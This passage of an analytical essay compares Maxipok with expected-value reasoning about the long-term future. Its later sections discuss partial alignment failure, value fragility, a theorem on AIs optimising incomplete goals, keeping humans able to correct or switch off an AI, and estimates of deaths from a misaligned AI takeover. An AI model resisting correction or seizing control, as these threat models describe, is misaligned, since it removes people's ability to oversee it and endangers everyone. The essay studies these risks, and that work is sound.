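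Suppose an action raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 80% to 90% and the value of surviving futures from 0.5 to 0.6. Expected value rises from 0.40 to 0.54. If we value the extra chance of survival at the old level of 0.5, the existential impact is 0.05 and the trajectory impact is 0.09. Using the new level of 0.6 makes them 0.06 and 0.08. The total is 0.14 either way, so the split is partly a matter of convention when an action changes both the chance of survival and the value of surviving futures.

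Ranking actions by the probability of catastrophe ignores the trajectory impact, and MacAskill and Assadi give an example where this leads to the wrong choice. In their example, small terrorist groups can kill everyone on Earth with advanced bioweapons. If the world's governments form a strong world government, the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century falls from 1% to 0%. But the new government also reduces cultural and moral diversity and locks in more authoritarian control, which makes civilisation 5% less valuable at every later time.

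| | Without the world government | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of avoiding extinction | 99% | 100% |
| Value of the future if humanity survives | K_b | 0.95 K_b |
| Expected value | 0.99 K_b | 0.95 K_b |

The existential impact is +0.01 K_b and the trajectory impact is −0.05 K_b, so forming the government loses 4% of K_b overall. It is still the recommended action under maxipok, because a 5% loss is too small to count as a catastrophe on any common definition and so does not affect the probability of catastrophe.

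The answer depends on the numbers, which are invented. The world government would be worth having if it eliminated an extinction risk of more than 5%. A real world government might also reduce the risk of nuclear war or of a reckless race to build AI, and the calculation should include those reductions too.

### Survival times flourishing

MacAskill uses a simpler model, in which the value of the future is the product of two numbers. *Surviving* is the chance that we avoid a future of near-zero value this century. *Flourishing* is how good we should expect the future to be if we do, as a share of the best feasible future. MacAskill's illustrative figures are 80% for surviving and 10% for flourishing, which give an expected value of 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08.

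Making survival certain would raise the expected value from 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 to 1 × 0.1 = 0.10. Raising flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good, since 0.8 × 0.125 is also 0.10. Raising flourishing to 100% would bring the expected value to 0.80, a gain 36 times as large as the gain from certain survival.

If we write *S* for surviving and *F* for flourishing, solving the survival problem completely gains (1 − *S*)*F* and solving the flourishing problem completely gains *S*(1 − *F*). The ratio between them is very sensitive to the inputs:

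| Surviving | Flourishing | Gain from perfect flourishing, compared with certain survival |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 1.9 times as large |
| 80% | 10% | 36 times |
| 95% | 5% | 361 times |
| 99% | 1% | 9,801 times |

In *Supplement*, MacAskill (2026) puts the ratio at around 100, after allowing for uncertainty about both inputs. The product also rests on some simplifications, including that our actions now don't affect the chance of surviving later centuries. That chance then multiplies the value of every option equally and drops out of the comparison.

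The cut-off is another simplification. MacAskill counts a future as near zero only if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero, so a future that achieves 1% of the best feasible value counts as survival. By this definition, most of the ways a future can disappoint are failures of flourishing. To see how much this matters, we can apply two cut-offs to the invented example with six futures, assuming that preventing a catastrophe gives us an average non-catastrophic future instead.

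| What counts as a catastrophe | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Gain from preventing every catastrophe | Gain from making every other future near-best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value within 0.1 points of zero | 90% | 6.2 points | 34.25 points |
| Loss of at least 50% of the value | 50% | 27.25 points | 8.5 points |

Flourishing looks more than five times as important as preventing catastrophe under the first cut-off, but preventing catastrophe looks more than three times as important under the second. The futures and their probabilities are the same in both rows. The results differ mainly because the mediocre lock-in is labelled a flourishing problem in the first row and a catastrophe in the second. A large ratio in MacAskill's table is therefore evidence that most of the expected loss lies outside near-worthless futures, but it is not an argument against preventing catastrophes more broadly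 defined.

### Which worlds get saved

The product also treats surviving and flourishing as independent, although they may be linked. In MacAskill's illustration, the world is equally likely to be well or badly run. In a well-run world, flourishing is 19% and the risk of existential catastrophe is 2%. In a badly run world, flourishing is 1% and the risk is 38%. On average, flourishing is 10% and the risk is 20%.

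Suppose you learn that you have prevented a catastrophe. Catastrophes are 19 times as likely in badly run worlds, so there is a 95% chance you live in one, and the future you saved has an expected value of only 1.9%. Eliminating all 20 points of risk would therefore raise expected value by about 0.4 points, rather than the 2 points you get from the simple product.

The two measures can disagree even if nobody can make any surviving future better. One project might eliminate the 2% risk in well-run worlds, while another might cut the risk in badly run worlds from 38% to 36%. Each project helps in only one kind of world, so each lowers the overall probability of catastrophe by one percentage point. But the first adds 0.19 points of expected value and the second adds 0.01.

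It also complicates the split between existential and trajectory impact. Well-run worlds survive more often, so the average surviving future in this example is worth 12%, not 10%. If we eliminate all the risk, the formula gives an existential impact of +2.4 points and a trajectory impact of −2.0 points. The trajectory impact is negative, even though no world has become worse, because the rescued worlds lower the average. Anyone using the formula should check whether K changes because futures improve or because different futures survive.

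The link could also run the other way, with takeover more likely in worlds that would otherwise have better futures. We don't know how much capability the best possible algorithms could get out of a given amount of computation. If they could get a lot, AI might reach dangerous levels faster, which would raise the risk of takeover, but each unit of computation might also produce more value. Preventing a takeover would then tend to save better-than-average futures. MacAskill thinks the argument about badly run worlds is stronger but says this is debatable.

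Extinction might also lose less value than the product suggests, because other intelligent life might eventually take our place. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species on Earth would develop a civilisation if only humans died out, and sees about an even chance that aliens would otherwise settle our region of space. A pandemic that killed only humans might therefore leave much of the future's value intact. A takeover by AI systems that spread through space and produced nothing of value could be worse than extinction, because they would also displace any aliens who would have used the resources there well.

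### When only the probability matters

Suppose every possible future is worth either nothing or some fixed amount *H*. The expected value of an action is then P_x × *H*. Since *H* is the same for every action, the action that most reduces the probability of catastrophe also has the highest expected value.

Real futures would not fall on exactly two points, so MacAskill and Assadi define a looser condition called Dichotomy. It holds if nearly all the probability lies in two clusters, one near zero and one at a high value, and if no action can move the future outside them. They also assume that we can meaningfully change the chance of ending up in the bad cluster, and that moving a future within a cluster matters very little compared with moving it between clusters. They consider both assumptions fairly innocuous.

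Suppose every bad future is worth between 0 and 0.01, and every good one between 0.99 and 1. One action gives an 82% chance of a good future and another gives 80%. Even if the first leads to the worst of the good and bad futures and the second to the best of each, the first still has the higher expected value, 0.812 against 0.802. But if the first action's chance is only 80.5%, its expected value could be as low as 0.797, and the ranking by expected value could reverse. With ranges this narrow, the two measures are certain to agree only when the actions' risks of a bad future differ by more than about one percentage point.

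Few individual projects change the risk by that much. A project that reduces it by 0.01 percentage points adds about 0.0001 to expected value. With an 80% chance of survival, a reform that makes every good future better by 0.001 adds 0.0008, eight times as much, without moving any future out of its cluster. The reform adds more because it improves all the good futures, while the safety project changes the outcome in only one case in 10,000. The assumption about movement within clusters therefore depends on how much our actions can change quality compared with how much they can change risk, and a narrow cluster alone isn't enough to justify it.

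The measures can agree even if Dichotomy is false. If every available action leaves K unchanged, the trajectory term is zero and the rankings match, however widely the futures vary in value. That could happen if nothing short of an existential catastrophe had lasting effects. MacAskill and Assadi reject this view because they expect some values and institutions to become locked in. To show that Maxipok gives bad advice, a critic needs to show both that futures of intermediate value are possible and that our actions can affect which future occurs.

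### Would survivors converge on the best future?

In his reply to Beckstead, Bostrom raised the possibility that many sufficiently good civilisations would, over time, "asymptote to the optimal track". If a civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value could be expected to reach 90%, there would be few futures in between. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to the gravity acting on an object passing a planet, which either escapes or falls into orbit or onto the surface.

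Their main counterexample is an immortal dictator who rules the world. Neither cultural evolution nor competition would force such a ruler to change course, so the future would depend on what the dictator happened to want. The dictator might learn what is morally best and not care, or might suspect that moral arguments would be persuasive and avoid hearing them to keep the same goals. Societies without a dictator could fail in similar ways, or find that earlier decisions had limited their options.

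The best argument for convergence comes from economics. People quickly run out of things to buy for themselves, but someone who wants to help others can always help more. Suppose a person gets 100 × ln(*x*) units of satisfaction from spending *x* on themselves, and one unit from each unit of wealth they spend on doing good. Once they have spent 100 on themselves, each further unit gives them more satisfaction if they spend it on doing good. They would therefore keep everything if their wealth were 100, but give away 99.99% if it were a million. If future people are enormously rich, even those with weak moral motives could spend nearly all of their resources on doing good.

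MacAskill and Assadi raise several problems with this. Some selfish desires have no limit, such as the desire to live as long as possible or to own as many galaxies as possible. A person who wants to be richer than everyone else would be satisfied once they were, but if many people want this, they can compete without limit. People's moral goals may also be mistaken. For example, a civilisation could converge on sincerely spending 99.99% of its wealth on temples to its god, which may not be valuable.

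A commenter on the forum version of *Against Maxipok* defended convergence by distinguishing between kinds of moral motive. Two people who want to do whatever is morally right may come to agree as they pool their evidence, but sharing information won't bring together someone who wants to help chickens and someone who wants to help cows. This makes it more plausible that well-meaning people would reach similar conclusions, though those conclusions could still be wrong, and the argument doesn't apply to anyone who cares about something more specific. Futures run by such well-meaning people might cluster around a single level of value, but that level could be 20% of what is feasible just as easily as 95%.

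### Is a good future already close to the limit?

Dichotomy would also hold if value had a low upper limit, because almost any decent future would then come close to it. Common-sense utopia, with its hundred billion happy people, seems to many of us to achieve a large part of what is possible. One theory with this result adds up everyone's wellbeing and applies a function that levels off, such as tanh, to the total. If we measure wellbeing in units that give common-sense utopia a total of 3, its value is tanh(3), or about 0.995. A future with a billion times as much wellbeing would have a value of about 1, only half a percent better.

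This supports Maxipok only if the limit lies within a fairly narrow range. Many decent futures fall well short of the limit if it is too high, and there is not much left to protect if it is too low. For example, if the wellbeing that has already existed came to 2 on the same scale, the world would already have a value of 0.96, and the best possible future could add only 4%.

A more awkward problem is that the total includes everyone who has ever lived, anywhere. Whether we should spend money on preventing extinction could then depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, or on whether there are aliens in distant galaxies. MacAskill and Assadi find this absurd. Counting everyone also undermines the argument for Dichotomy. If the universe contains vast numbers of aliens, humanity can change the total only slightly, and a small stretch of any smooth curve is almost straight. Within our range,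 ten times as much happiness would then be about ten times as valuable, just as it would be without a limit.

MacAskill and Assadi also argue that a limit on goodness is no help without a limit on badness. In their example, we are heading for common-sense Infernotopia, the solar system filled with suffering, and could deploy a technology that might bring civilisation to a painless end before the suffering starts. If it fails, there will be ten times as many victims. If that is ten times as bad, we should deploy the technology only if it has more than a 90% chance of success. They find that at least fairly plausible, whereas we don't think the same way about multiplying utopias.

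If badness has no limit, bad futures range from slightly worse than nothing to almost unimaginably terrible instead of clustering together, and the best action might be to make the terrible ones less bad. Raising a future's value from −10,000 to −5,000 does enormous good but prevents no catastrophe, because the outcome is catastrophic either way.

The commenter who gave the example of chickens and cows also doubted that a future could contain vast numbers of lives not worth living, because beings who could end their own lives would do so. The commenter made an exception for suffering created deliberately as a threat. The argument also fails for beings who can't end their lives, presumably including the inhabitants of Infernotopia. It is a reason to think such futures unlikely, but when the possible losses are this large, even a very unlikely future can outweigh everything else.

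### Are the best things thousands of times better?

The last argument supposes that there is some best way to use matter and energy, which MacAskill and Assadi call "valorium". If happiness is all that matters, valorium is whatever produces the most happiness per unit of energy. If valorium is thousands of times better than anything else people are likely to make, then a civilisation that produces it has an excellent future, and any other civilisation's future is almost worthless by comparison. This argument depends on neither convergence nor a limit on value.

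More precisely, their claim, which they call *extremity of the best*, is that the average value per unit of resources is more than a thousand times as great for the best uses as for all other likely uses that have positive value.

This claim does not follow from the fact that almost all possible arrangements of matter are worthless. Almost all possible arrangements also fail to be a working car, yet General Motors makes cars reliably. The value of the future depends on how people are likely to use their resources, and some of them will be trying to do something good.

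Some people report experiences that support the claim. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Fyodor Dostoevsky said of the moments before his epileptic seizures that a person could give up ten years of life for a few seconds of such bliss. If we take Dostoevsky literally and count "a few" as five, each of those seconds was worth over 60 million ordinary ones. Surveys give less dramatic results. In one, over half of the respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense, and many gave much higher ratios. That suggests that intense experiences can differ greatly in intensity, but a factor of two is much smaller than a factor of a thousand.

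Psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical stimuli, gives some evidence against the claim. Our perceptions of light, sound and weight roughly follow Weber–Fechner laws, under which each doubling of the stimulus adds about the same amount to the sensation. Some research suggests that pleasant feelings work the same way. If so, increasing the cause of a pleasure a thousandfold, which is about ten doublings, increases the pleasure by only about ten equal steps.

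Both sets of evidence could be right. Holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one newborn, while holding a newborn is many orders of magnitude better than eating ice cream. The law would then apply within each kind of experience, and the huge differences would be between different kinds.

MacAskill and Assadi also ask readers to choose between two ways to spend ten years. In the first, every moment is as good as the best moments of your life so far. In the second, you have three days of the best experience possible for any being, followed by almost ten years that are neither good nor bad. Three days is about a 1,200th of ten years, so anyone who prefers the first option must think that the best possible experience is less than about 1,200 times as good as the best they have known. Their own intuition is that the first option is better, or at least that the answer is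 unclear. Neither option involves a gamble, so a dislike of risk can't explain this intuition, though a lack of imagination might.

Human preferences may be a poor guide. An animal can lose all its future offspring in a few minutes by being killed, but it can't gain nearly as much in that time. Our ancestors were therefore under stronger selection pressure to feel intense pain than intense joy, and minds that didn't evolve under that pressure might be capable of much greater happiness than ours. The comparison is even harder if beauty or satisfied preferences also matter. For example, nobody knows how to tell whether fully appreciating the most beautiful thing possible would be worth more than a thousand ordinary sunsets.

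MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about extremity of the best. They think Dichotomy could fail even if that claim is true, because one group might use its share of the universe to make valorium while others use theirs for something else.

### Uncertainty fills in the middle

Since none of these arguments is conclusive, a reasonable person will give some weight to Dichotomy and some to its denial. MacAskill and Assadi argue that this uncertainty is usually enough to undermine Dichotomy. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that every future is worth either 0 or 1, and a 50% chance that values are spread evenly between the two. You should then think there is a 40% chance that the future will be worth between 0.1 and 0.9.

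They admit that this argument is too quick, because much more may be at stake if the two-cluster theory is true. For example, the best future might be worth 1,000 units under that theory, while no future is worth more than 1 under the other. On a scale that runs to 1,000, all futures under the second theory are close to zero, so the overall distribution has two clusters again.

This could rescue Dichotomy only if the theories that support it also make the best futures much better. For convergence, the link would have to be moral realism. Perhaps civilisations will converge only if there are moral facts to discover, and perhaps more is at stake if there are. But moral facts wouldn't guarantee convergence, because people can ignore them. Theories with an upper limit on value seem to make the best futures less valuable than theories without one. MacAskill and Assadi try five methods of putting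 moral theories on a common scale, and none of them makes the best future better on the theory with a limit.

Extremity of the best is the exception, because on two of the five methods it does make the best futures better. But those methods also give ever more weight to ever more extreme theories, until the average has no finite value, so MacAskill and Assadi don't trust the result. That seems right, but someone who found a way to limit this fanaticism without discarding the two methods could still end up with something close to Dichotomy.

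Uncertainty matters for choosing actions too. With MacAskill's figures of 80% and 10%, adding a percentage point to flourishing is worth eight times as much as adding one to survival. A project with a one-in-eight chance of adding a point to flourishing would be as good as one certain to add a point to survival. Beckstead made the more general point in 2013 that, unless we are highly confident that surviving civilisations converge, Bostrom's argument can't by itself establish that reducing existential risk comes first.

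### What defenders of Maxipok reply

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who with Ord had proposed defining existential catastrophe by lost expected value, wrote the most detailed reply to the forum version of *Against Maxipok*. He objected that a rule of thumb can't be true or false (*All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*).

MacAskill and Assadi argue against a more precise claim, that in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action that is near-best overall is also close to near-best at reducing existential risk. In their illustration, an action that achieves 90% of the greatest possible gain would have to achieve at least 88% of the greatest possible existential impact. Cotton-Barratt, who was once broadly in favour of Maxipok, thinks this claim is much stronger than what Bostrom meant and doubts that he himself ever believed it.

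A single good counterexample refutes the precise claim, but people drop a rule of thumb only when they have a better one. MacAskill and Assadi suggest working on "grand challenges", events where our decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Cotton-Barratt replies that they don't show that people would do more good by pursuing these than by following Maxipok. This criticism is fair, because the world-government case shows that the two measures can rank options differently, but not how often they do.

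Cotton-Barratt suspects that most lock-ins that keep us from the best outcomes would destroy over 90% of the value. This is a weaker form of Dichotomy, but it might be enough, because if he is right, following Maxipok already means trying to prevent most of those lock-ins.

That may be compatible with much of what MacAskill believes. Flourishing of 10% is an average, and very different sets of futures could produce it. One surviving future in ten might be near-best and the other nine almost worthless. In that case, weak Dichotomy is true, and someone who counts the nine as catastrophes and minimises the probability of catastrophe will act roughly as if they were maximising expected value. Or every surviving future might be worth about 10%, in which case there is only one cluster and the best strategy is to improve all of them a little. We can't tell from MacAskill's figure alone which is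 closer to the truth.

Weak Dichotomy also allows exceptions, which could matter a great deal. Suppose nine out of ten lock-ins destroy 95% of the value, but we can do almost nothing about them, while the tenth destroys 30% and is easy to prevent. Most lock-ins would then be catastrophes, but the best project would be to prevent the tenth, which has no weight under Maxipok. To support Maxipok, weak Dichotomy has to hold for the lock-ins that we can do something about.

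Maxipok and expected value both require a judgement about how to reduce existential risk, and people disagree about this for AI. Some think we should stop or slow AI development, and others think we should press on so that careful developers solve alignment before reckless ones build a dangerous system. A reader of the newsletter version of *Against Maxipok* objects that Maxipok assumes we know how to reduce the risk, and argues that there is little point in discussing anything else until we know which side is right. This is no reason to prefer expected value, which also requires a judgement about how good the surviving futures would be.

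The practical case for Maxipok is perhaps strongest when people must act together, since rival governments may find it easier to agree not to end the world than on which values to lock in. The forum commenter who made this point added that moving away from Maxipok brings us closer to "pivotal acts", drastic steps one group takes to change the world's course without everyone else's consent.

If so, an altruist with accurate estimates of expected value might still do better by campaigning for a simple rule against catastrophe. Suppose an agreement to prevent extinction would raise survival from 80% to 82% and has a 50% chance of being signed, while an agreement on good values would raise flourishing from 10% to 11% and has a 5% chance. The first adds 0.001 to expected value and the second adds 0.0004, even though the second would be worth four times as much if both were signed. Following Maxipok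 is right in this case because agreement on good values is so much harder to get, which doesn't depend on any assumption about clusters.

But agreeing to prevent extinction doesn't always leave the future open. In the world-government case, the governments agree only on the need to stop bioterrorism, and the institution they create to do it locks in authoritarian control. Some trajectory changes also don't require anyone to agree on values. MacAskill and Assadi suggest temporary bans on claiming resources in space, and clauses that make major treaties expire unless governments renew them. A government could support either proposal because it hopes to get its own way later, or because it fears a rival would get its way now.

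## Partial failures of alignment

Whether likely futures cluster near two values depends partly on what happens when alignment partly fails. An AI might have almost the right goals. It might take over but leave people alive. Several groups might divide the universe's resources, with only some using their share well. Or people might gradually hand over decisions to machines until humans control nothing important, without any identifiable takeover.

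| Outcome | Is it extinction? | Does it lose at least 90% of the value? | What the loss fraction depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with slightly wrong values | Only if people die as a result | Only if small errors ruin nearly everything | How fast the loss grows with the error |
| Takeover that spares people | No | Yes, unless the AI's own projects are worth something | What the AI does with the rest of the universe |
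| Divided resources | No | Only if good uses yield a tenth of the possible value or less | The size of each share and how value grows with it |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Not in itself | Depends on where it ends | How well the eventual decision-makers choose |

A takeover that spares people may still be an almost total failure. In the panda world, where a misaligned AI conserves *Homo sapiens* and little else of value, everyone might survive while nearly 100% of the value is lost.

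### Do small errors cause small losses?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* that partial failures of alignment often cause total ones. According to the essay, a future not shaped by goals inherited in detail from human morality "will contain almost nothing of worth". He imagines a mind that has nearly all human values but lacks boredom, so it spends the rest of time replaying one excellent experience. Another mind wants the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. A third makes real discoveries but places no value on conscious experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them.

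Yudkowsky does not expect evolution or intelligence to supply the missing value. Any efficient agent explores somewhat, but most would then settle on the best option found so far and repeat it. Humans want novelty for its own sake because of peculiarities in how they evolved. He also claims that more than one possible error would destroy all value on its own, though he grants that not every error would.

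*On the fragility of values* gives a reason for optimism about a different kind of error, in which an AI maximises the sum of a complete account of human values and some unrelated goal. The resulting world is still good, under an assumption about how the two compare in size. Values would then be fragile while someone is trying to define them, but fairly robust once an AI has the full definition. A commenter adds that leaving out something people value only as a means to other things would do no harm, and gives autonomy as a likely example. But many people would say they value autonomy for itself, so even deciding which omissions are harmless requires an accurate account of what people want.

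How much an AI with a slight concern for people would spend on human values depends on how value is assumed to grow with resources. Suppose an AI controls the universe's resources and gives human values a weight of 1% and paperclips a weight of 99%. If the value of each grows in proportion to the resources spent on it, the AI does best by spending everything on paperclips. If the value of each grows with the logarithm of those resources, the AI does best by spending 1% on human values.

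### A theorem about what a goal leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proved a version of the fragility claim. The researchers model the world as a list of attributes people care about. People always prefer more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs. A designer gives a robot a goal that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world to score better on that goal.

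Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. People's utility is the sum of the four, and the squares of the four can't add up to more than 100 because attention and screen space are limited. The designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement. Utility rises at first, levels off, and then falls below its starting point. The same happens whichever two attributes they choose.

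The main theorem concerns how far the fall can go. Pick any level of utility, however low. Optimising any incomplete goal will eventually take people below it if two conditions hold:

- The set of states that are both feasible and at least as good as any given level must be *compact*. Loosely, if you change the world far enough in any direction, you reach a state that is either impossible or worse.
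- At least one attribute missing from the goal must be able to fall low enough.

An invented example illustrates the conditions. Let *x* be an attribute in the goal and *y* one that the goal leaves out. Resources require that *x* + *y* ≤ 0, and people's utility is −*e*^(−*x*) − *e*^(−*y*), so each further unit lost from an attribute lowers utility by more than the one before. When both attributes are at 0, utility is −2. The robot raises *x* by lowering *y* as far as it can. Utility ends at about −3.1 if the lower limit on *y* is −1, and at about −22,000 if the limit is −10.

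The first condition fails if people's utility is instead 2*x* + *y*. They then always value *x* twice as much as *y*, so every unit moved from *y* to *x* makes them better off, and the robot can keep helping them indefinitely even though its goal is incomplete. The theorem therefore relies on trade-offs that start out worthwhile and later stop being so. Such trade-offs are common, because the more people have of one thing, the less they will give up to get more of it.

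The theorem also covers only attributes that the goal leaves out entirely. We can adapt the website example to compare leaving an attribute out with giving it slightly too little weight. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero and the AI finds the best outcome according to its mistaken goal. In the middle column, value is the sum of the four attributes. In the last column, value is their product, so a future that completely lacks any one attribute is worth nothing.

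| Error in the AI's goal | Value lost if attributes add | Value lost if attributes multiply |
|---|---|---|
| One attribute gets 80% of its proper weight | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| One attribute is missing | 13% | 100% |
| Two attributes are missing | 29% | 100% |

Yudkowsky's examples belong in the last column, since endless repetition makes an excellent experience nearly worthless. Each example also leaves out a value entirely, so someone can agree with him about boredom and still expect an AI that slightly undervalues novelty to produce a nearly ideal future. The dispute is over which kind of error training is likely to produce, which the theorem doesn't address.

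Even a goal that includes everything important must specify how to combine those things. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) considers three AI systems that all aim at human welfare. One maximises total welfare, and might create an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. Another maximises average welfare, which could lead it to keep the population small, by anything from birth control to killing. The third cares only about the worst-off person, and redistributes until everyone has the same amount. Philosophers have defended versions of all three aims, so an AI could follow a respectable moral theory and still produce a future that supporters of the other two would consider terrible.

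### Keeping the ability to correct the goal

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show how to avoid their result. If the robot leaves every attribute outside its goal exactly as it was, any progress towards the goal makes people better off. This is difficult because the robot would have to avoid affecting a large set of things that nobody has listed.

People can instead revise the goal or switch the robot off at regular intervals. This doesn't help in the worst case, where the robot ruins something important for a minuscule gain, and the safest choice is to switch it off immediately. It does help if the robot never wastes resources, so that it reduces one thing only to get more of another. People can then tell it to pursue whatever currently matters most to them per unit of resources, and change the instruction as their needs change. Each short step makes them better off, as long as the robot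 works slowly enough for people to react and doesn't resist the changes. If it also holds everything outside the current goal constant, a suitable series of goals leads to the best feasible state.

The same flawed goal can cause a very small loss of value if people can correct the AI, and an almost total loss if they can't. To estimate the fraction of value lost, we need to know both how far the AI's values differ from ours and how long it will act on them before anyone can change them.

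### What a future run by AI might be worth

So far, we have judged the future an AI creates by how well it serves human goals. A civilisation of AI systems might also be valuable in its own right. Christiano calls an unaligned AI a good successor if he would rather give it control than accept a gamble with a 90% chance of aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If extinction is worth 0 and a future with aligned AI is worth 1, a future controlled by a good successor is worth at least 0.9.

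He guessed that what unaligned AI does for its own reasons would be valuable enough to recover about 25% of the expected value lost by building it. He was very unsure, and thought that more reflection could lower his estimate to zero or raise it above 90%. In the invented example with six futures, takeover was worth nothing. If it were worth 0.25 instead, the expected value lost would fall only from 44.25% to 41.75%. But the probability of losing at least 90% of the value would fall from 15% to 5%, because takeover would then lose only 75%.

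Christiano thinks AI systems can be compared as aptly to an automated PepsiCo, spreading through space in pursuit of something like profit, as to children. Optimists often make the comparison to children, and expect AI systems to create strange art of their own in space. Christiano also separates whether an AI has experiences that matter from whether its goals are worth achieving. An AI could deserve kind treatment and still make terrible use of a galaxy. He thinks its goals matter most for the long-run future.

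Still, he believes that some unaligned systems would be good successors. One of his reasons is the golden rule, by which we should be as generous as we would want another civilisation to be if our existence depended on its choice. He would nevertheless much prefer aligned AI, because handing the universe to an unaligned AI would end people's deliberation about the future. With aligned AI, they could take their time deciding what kind of future they want, including whether to share it with other minds.

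*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that low estimates often rest on a stereotype that an AI will have alien or random preferences unless someone makes an extraordinary effort to prevent it. The essay cites a Twitter poll as evidence that this stereotype is influential. A poll can show what people have in mind when they call such futures worthless, but not what AI systems will want. An AI with many humanlike goals might produce a future worth far more than one full of paperclips, but by Yudkowsky's argument, it might also lack the one goal without which the others are pointless.

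### AI that cares slightly about people

In the comments on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, an essay by Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares, Soares and Christiano discussed the narrower question of whether an AI that had taken over would care so little about humans that it killed them all. Christiano pointed out that people spend some of their resources, by his estimate well over a millionth, on what weaker creatures want, even when they get nothing in return. An AI with far less kindness than that might still let humanity live. He saw no basis for near-certainty that AI would have no such kindness, since humans are the only example so far of a very intelligent species.

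Soares replied that there are many ways to satisfy a creature's preferences, and that most of them would not go well for it. An AI might grant people's wishes before they were wise enough to wish for the right things. He also doubted that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. If he had five dollars to spend on helping fish, he would rather help them develop and learn the meaning of friendship, if he could, than just give them what they want. Christiano answered that ordinary kind people who notice that a creature hates their help will try something else. Soares became slightly more inclined to think that a misaligned AI might keep people around and alter them to suit its own preferences.

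A reader suggested that if an AI can have a trillionth part of kindness, it could also have a trillionth part of a taste for power over others or for watching its enemies suffer, and that being killed might be preferable. Christiano accepted that an AI might care about humans in ways that conflict with what we want, and said he was disputing only the claim that it would be completely indifferent. This possibility could matter more for expected value lost than the rest of the exchange, because a future with enough suffering has a loss fraction above 1.

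*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, roughly estimates that if misaligned AI takes over, the expected death toll is about half of the people alive and the chance of human extinction is about 25%. It attributes most of the extinction risk to industry expanding until the Earth is uninhabitable, and the rest to killing during the takeover and to AI systems that actively want people dead.

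These figures are well below 100% because keeping people alive would take so few of the AI's resources. It would probably delay the AI's expansion into space by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources it will eventually control. A slight motive could therefore be enough, whether the AI cares a little itself or expects some other civilisation to reward it for sparing us. It might not be enough if the AI is very impatient, or if rival systems are racing each other and can't risk any delay. One reader of the notes put the chance of an AI caring even a little at no more than 10–15%.

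Redwood Research thinks that moderate disagreements about these numbers should not change what most people do, since a takeover would probably make the future much worse even if everyone lived. That seems right if we add up value across the universe. If the AI uses a billionth of all resources for us and wastes the rest, the fraction of value lost is 0.999999999 instead of 1. But people alive today mostly want to go on living, so by their standards the difference between survival and extinction is enormous. A forecaster who estimates only the chance of extinction would report just a quarter of the takeover risk.

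### Dividing the resources

That calculation assumes that a billionth of the resources can produce only a billionth of the value. Suppose a share *s* of all resources goes to the best uses and the rest produces nothing, good or bad. If value grows in proportion to resources, the future is worth *s*. If returns diminish steeply, it could be worth something like *s*^0.1, an exponent chosen for illustration.

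| Share going to good uses | Value with proportional returns | Value with returns of *s*^0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One billionth | 0.0000001% | 13% |
| One millionth | 0.0001% | 25% |
| 1% | 1% | 63% |
| 10% | 10% | 79% |
| 50% | 50% | 93% |

Avoiding a loss of 90% of the value requires more than a tenth of all resources to go to good uses if returns are proportional, but only slightly more than one ten-billionth if returns diminish steeply. Two people who expect the same division of the universe could therefore disagree about whether it is a catastrophe or fairly good.

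They would also disagree about what to do. If returns are proportional, raising the share of good uses from 1% to 2% adds as much value as raising it from 50% to 51%. If value is *s*^0.1, the first change adds about 4.5 percentage points of value and the second about 0.2. Going from 0% to 1% adds 63 points. Someone who believes in such returns should therefore focus above all on getting good uses *some* share, and worry much less about its size.

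*Beyond Existential Risk* points out that a small share of resources going to good uses is enough only if the other groups don't produce anything bad. Suppose that good uses get 60% of resources, that 10% goes to producing suffering, and that value is proportional to resources. If suffering counts four times as heavily as an equal amount of good, the future is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If it counts ten times as heavily, the future is worth −0.4, and extinction would be better. MacAskill's rough estimate for this weight was between four and ten, so even the sign of the result is uncertain.

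The division might run through each person's spending instead of along borders, with part of a fortune going to personal use, part to real moral goods and part to mistaken ones. MacAskill and Assadi suggest that giving better moral views slightly more representation when people settle space could slightly improve the whole future. Such a change would rarely affect the probability of catastrophe, because it would seldom move the future's total value across a threshold.

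One objection is that a future divided among very many groups would be almost impossible to influence. Suppose there are 10,000 equal groups, and each independently has a 30% chance of using its resources well. The share of resources used well will be between 29% and 31% about 97% of the time. Persuading one more group to use its resources well adds only 0.01% of the possible value, whereas persuading a single group that controlled everything would decide the whole future.

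The objection is correct about efforts aimed at one group. But education, better institutions or better AI advice might affect all of them. If such a change raises each group's chance of using its resources well from 30% to 31%, expected value rises by one percentage point with proportional returns, whether there are 10,000 groups or only one. Division makes the result more predictable without changing the average:

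| | One group controls everything | 10,000 equal groups |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value lost, proportional returns | 70% | 70% |
| Expected value lost, returns of *s*^0.1 | 70% | 11% |
| Chance of losing at least 50%, proportional returns | 70% | Almost 100% |
| Chance of losing at least 90%, proportional returns | 70% | Almost 0% |

Dividing power greatly raises or greatly lowers the probability of catastrophe, depending on the threshold for catastrophe. If returns are proportional, it does not change the expected value lost. Real groups would copy, trade with and conquer one another, so their choices would not be independent, and the true result would lie between the two columns.

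### Losing influence without a takeover

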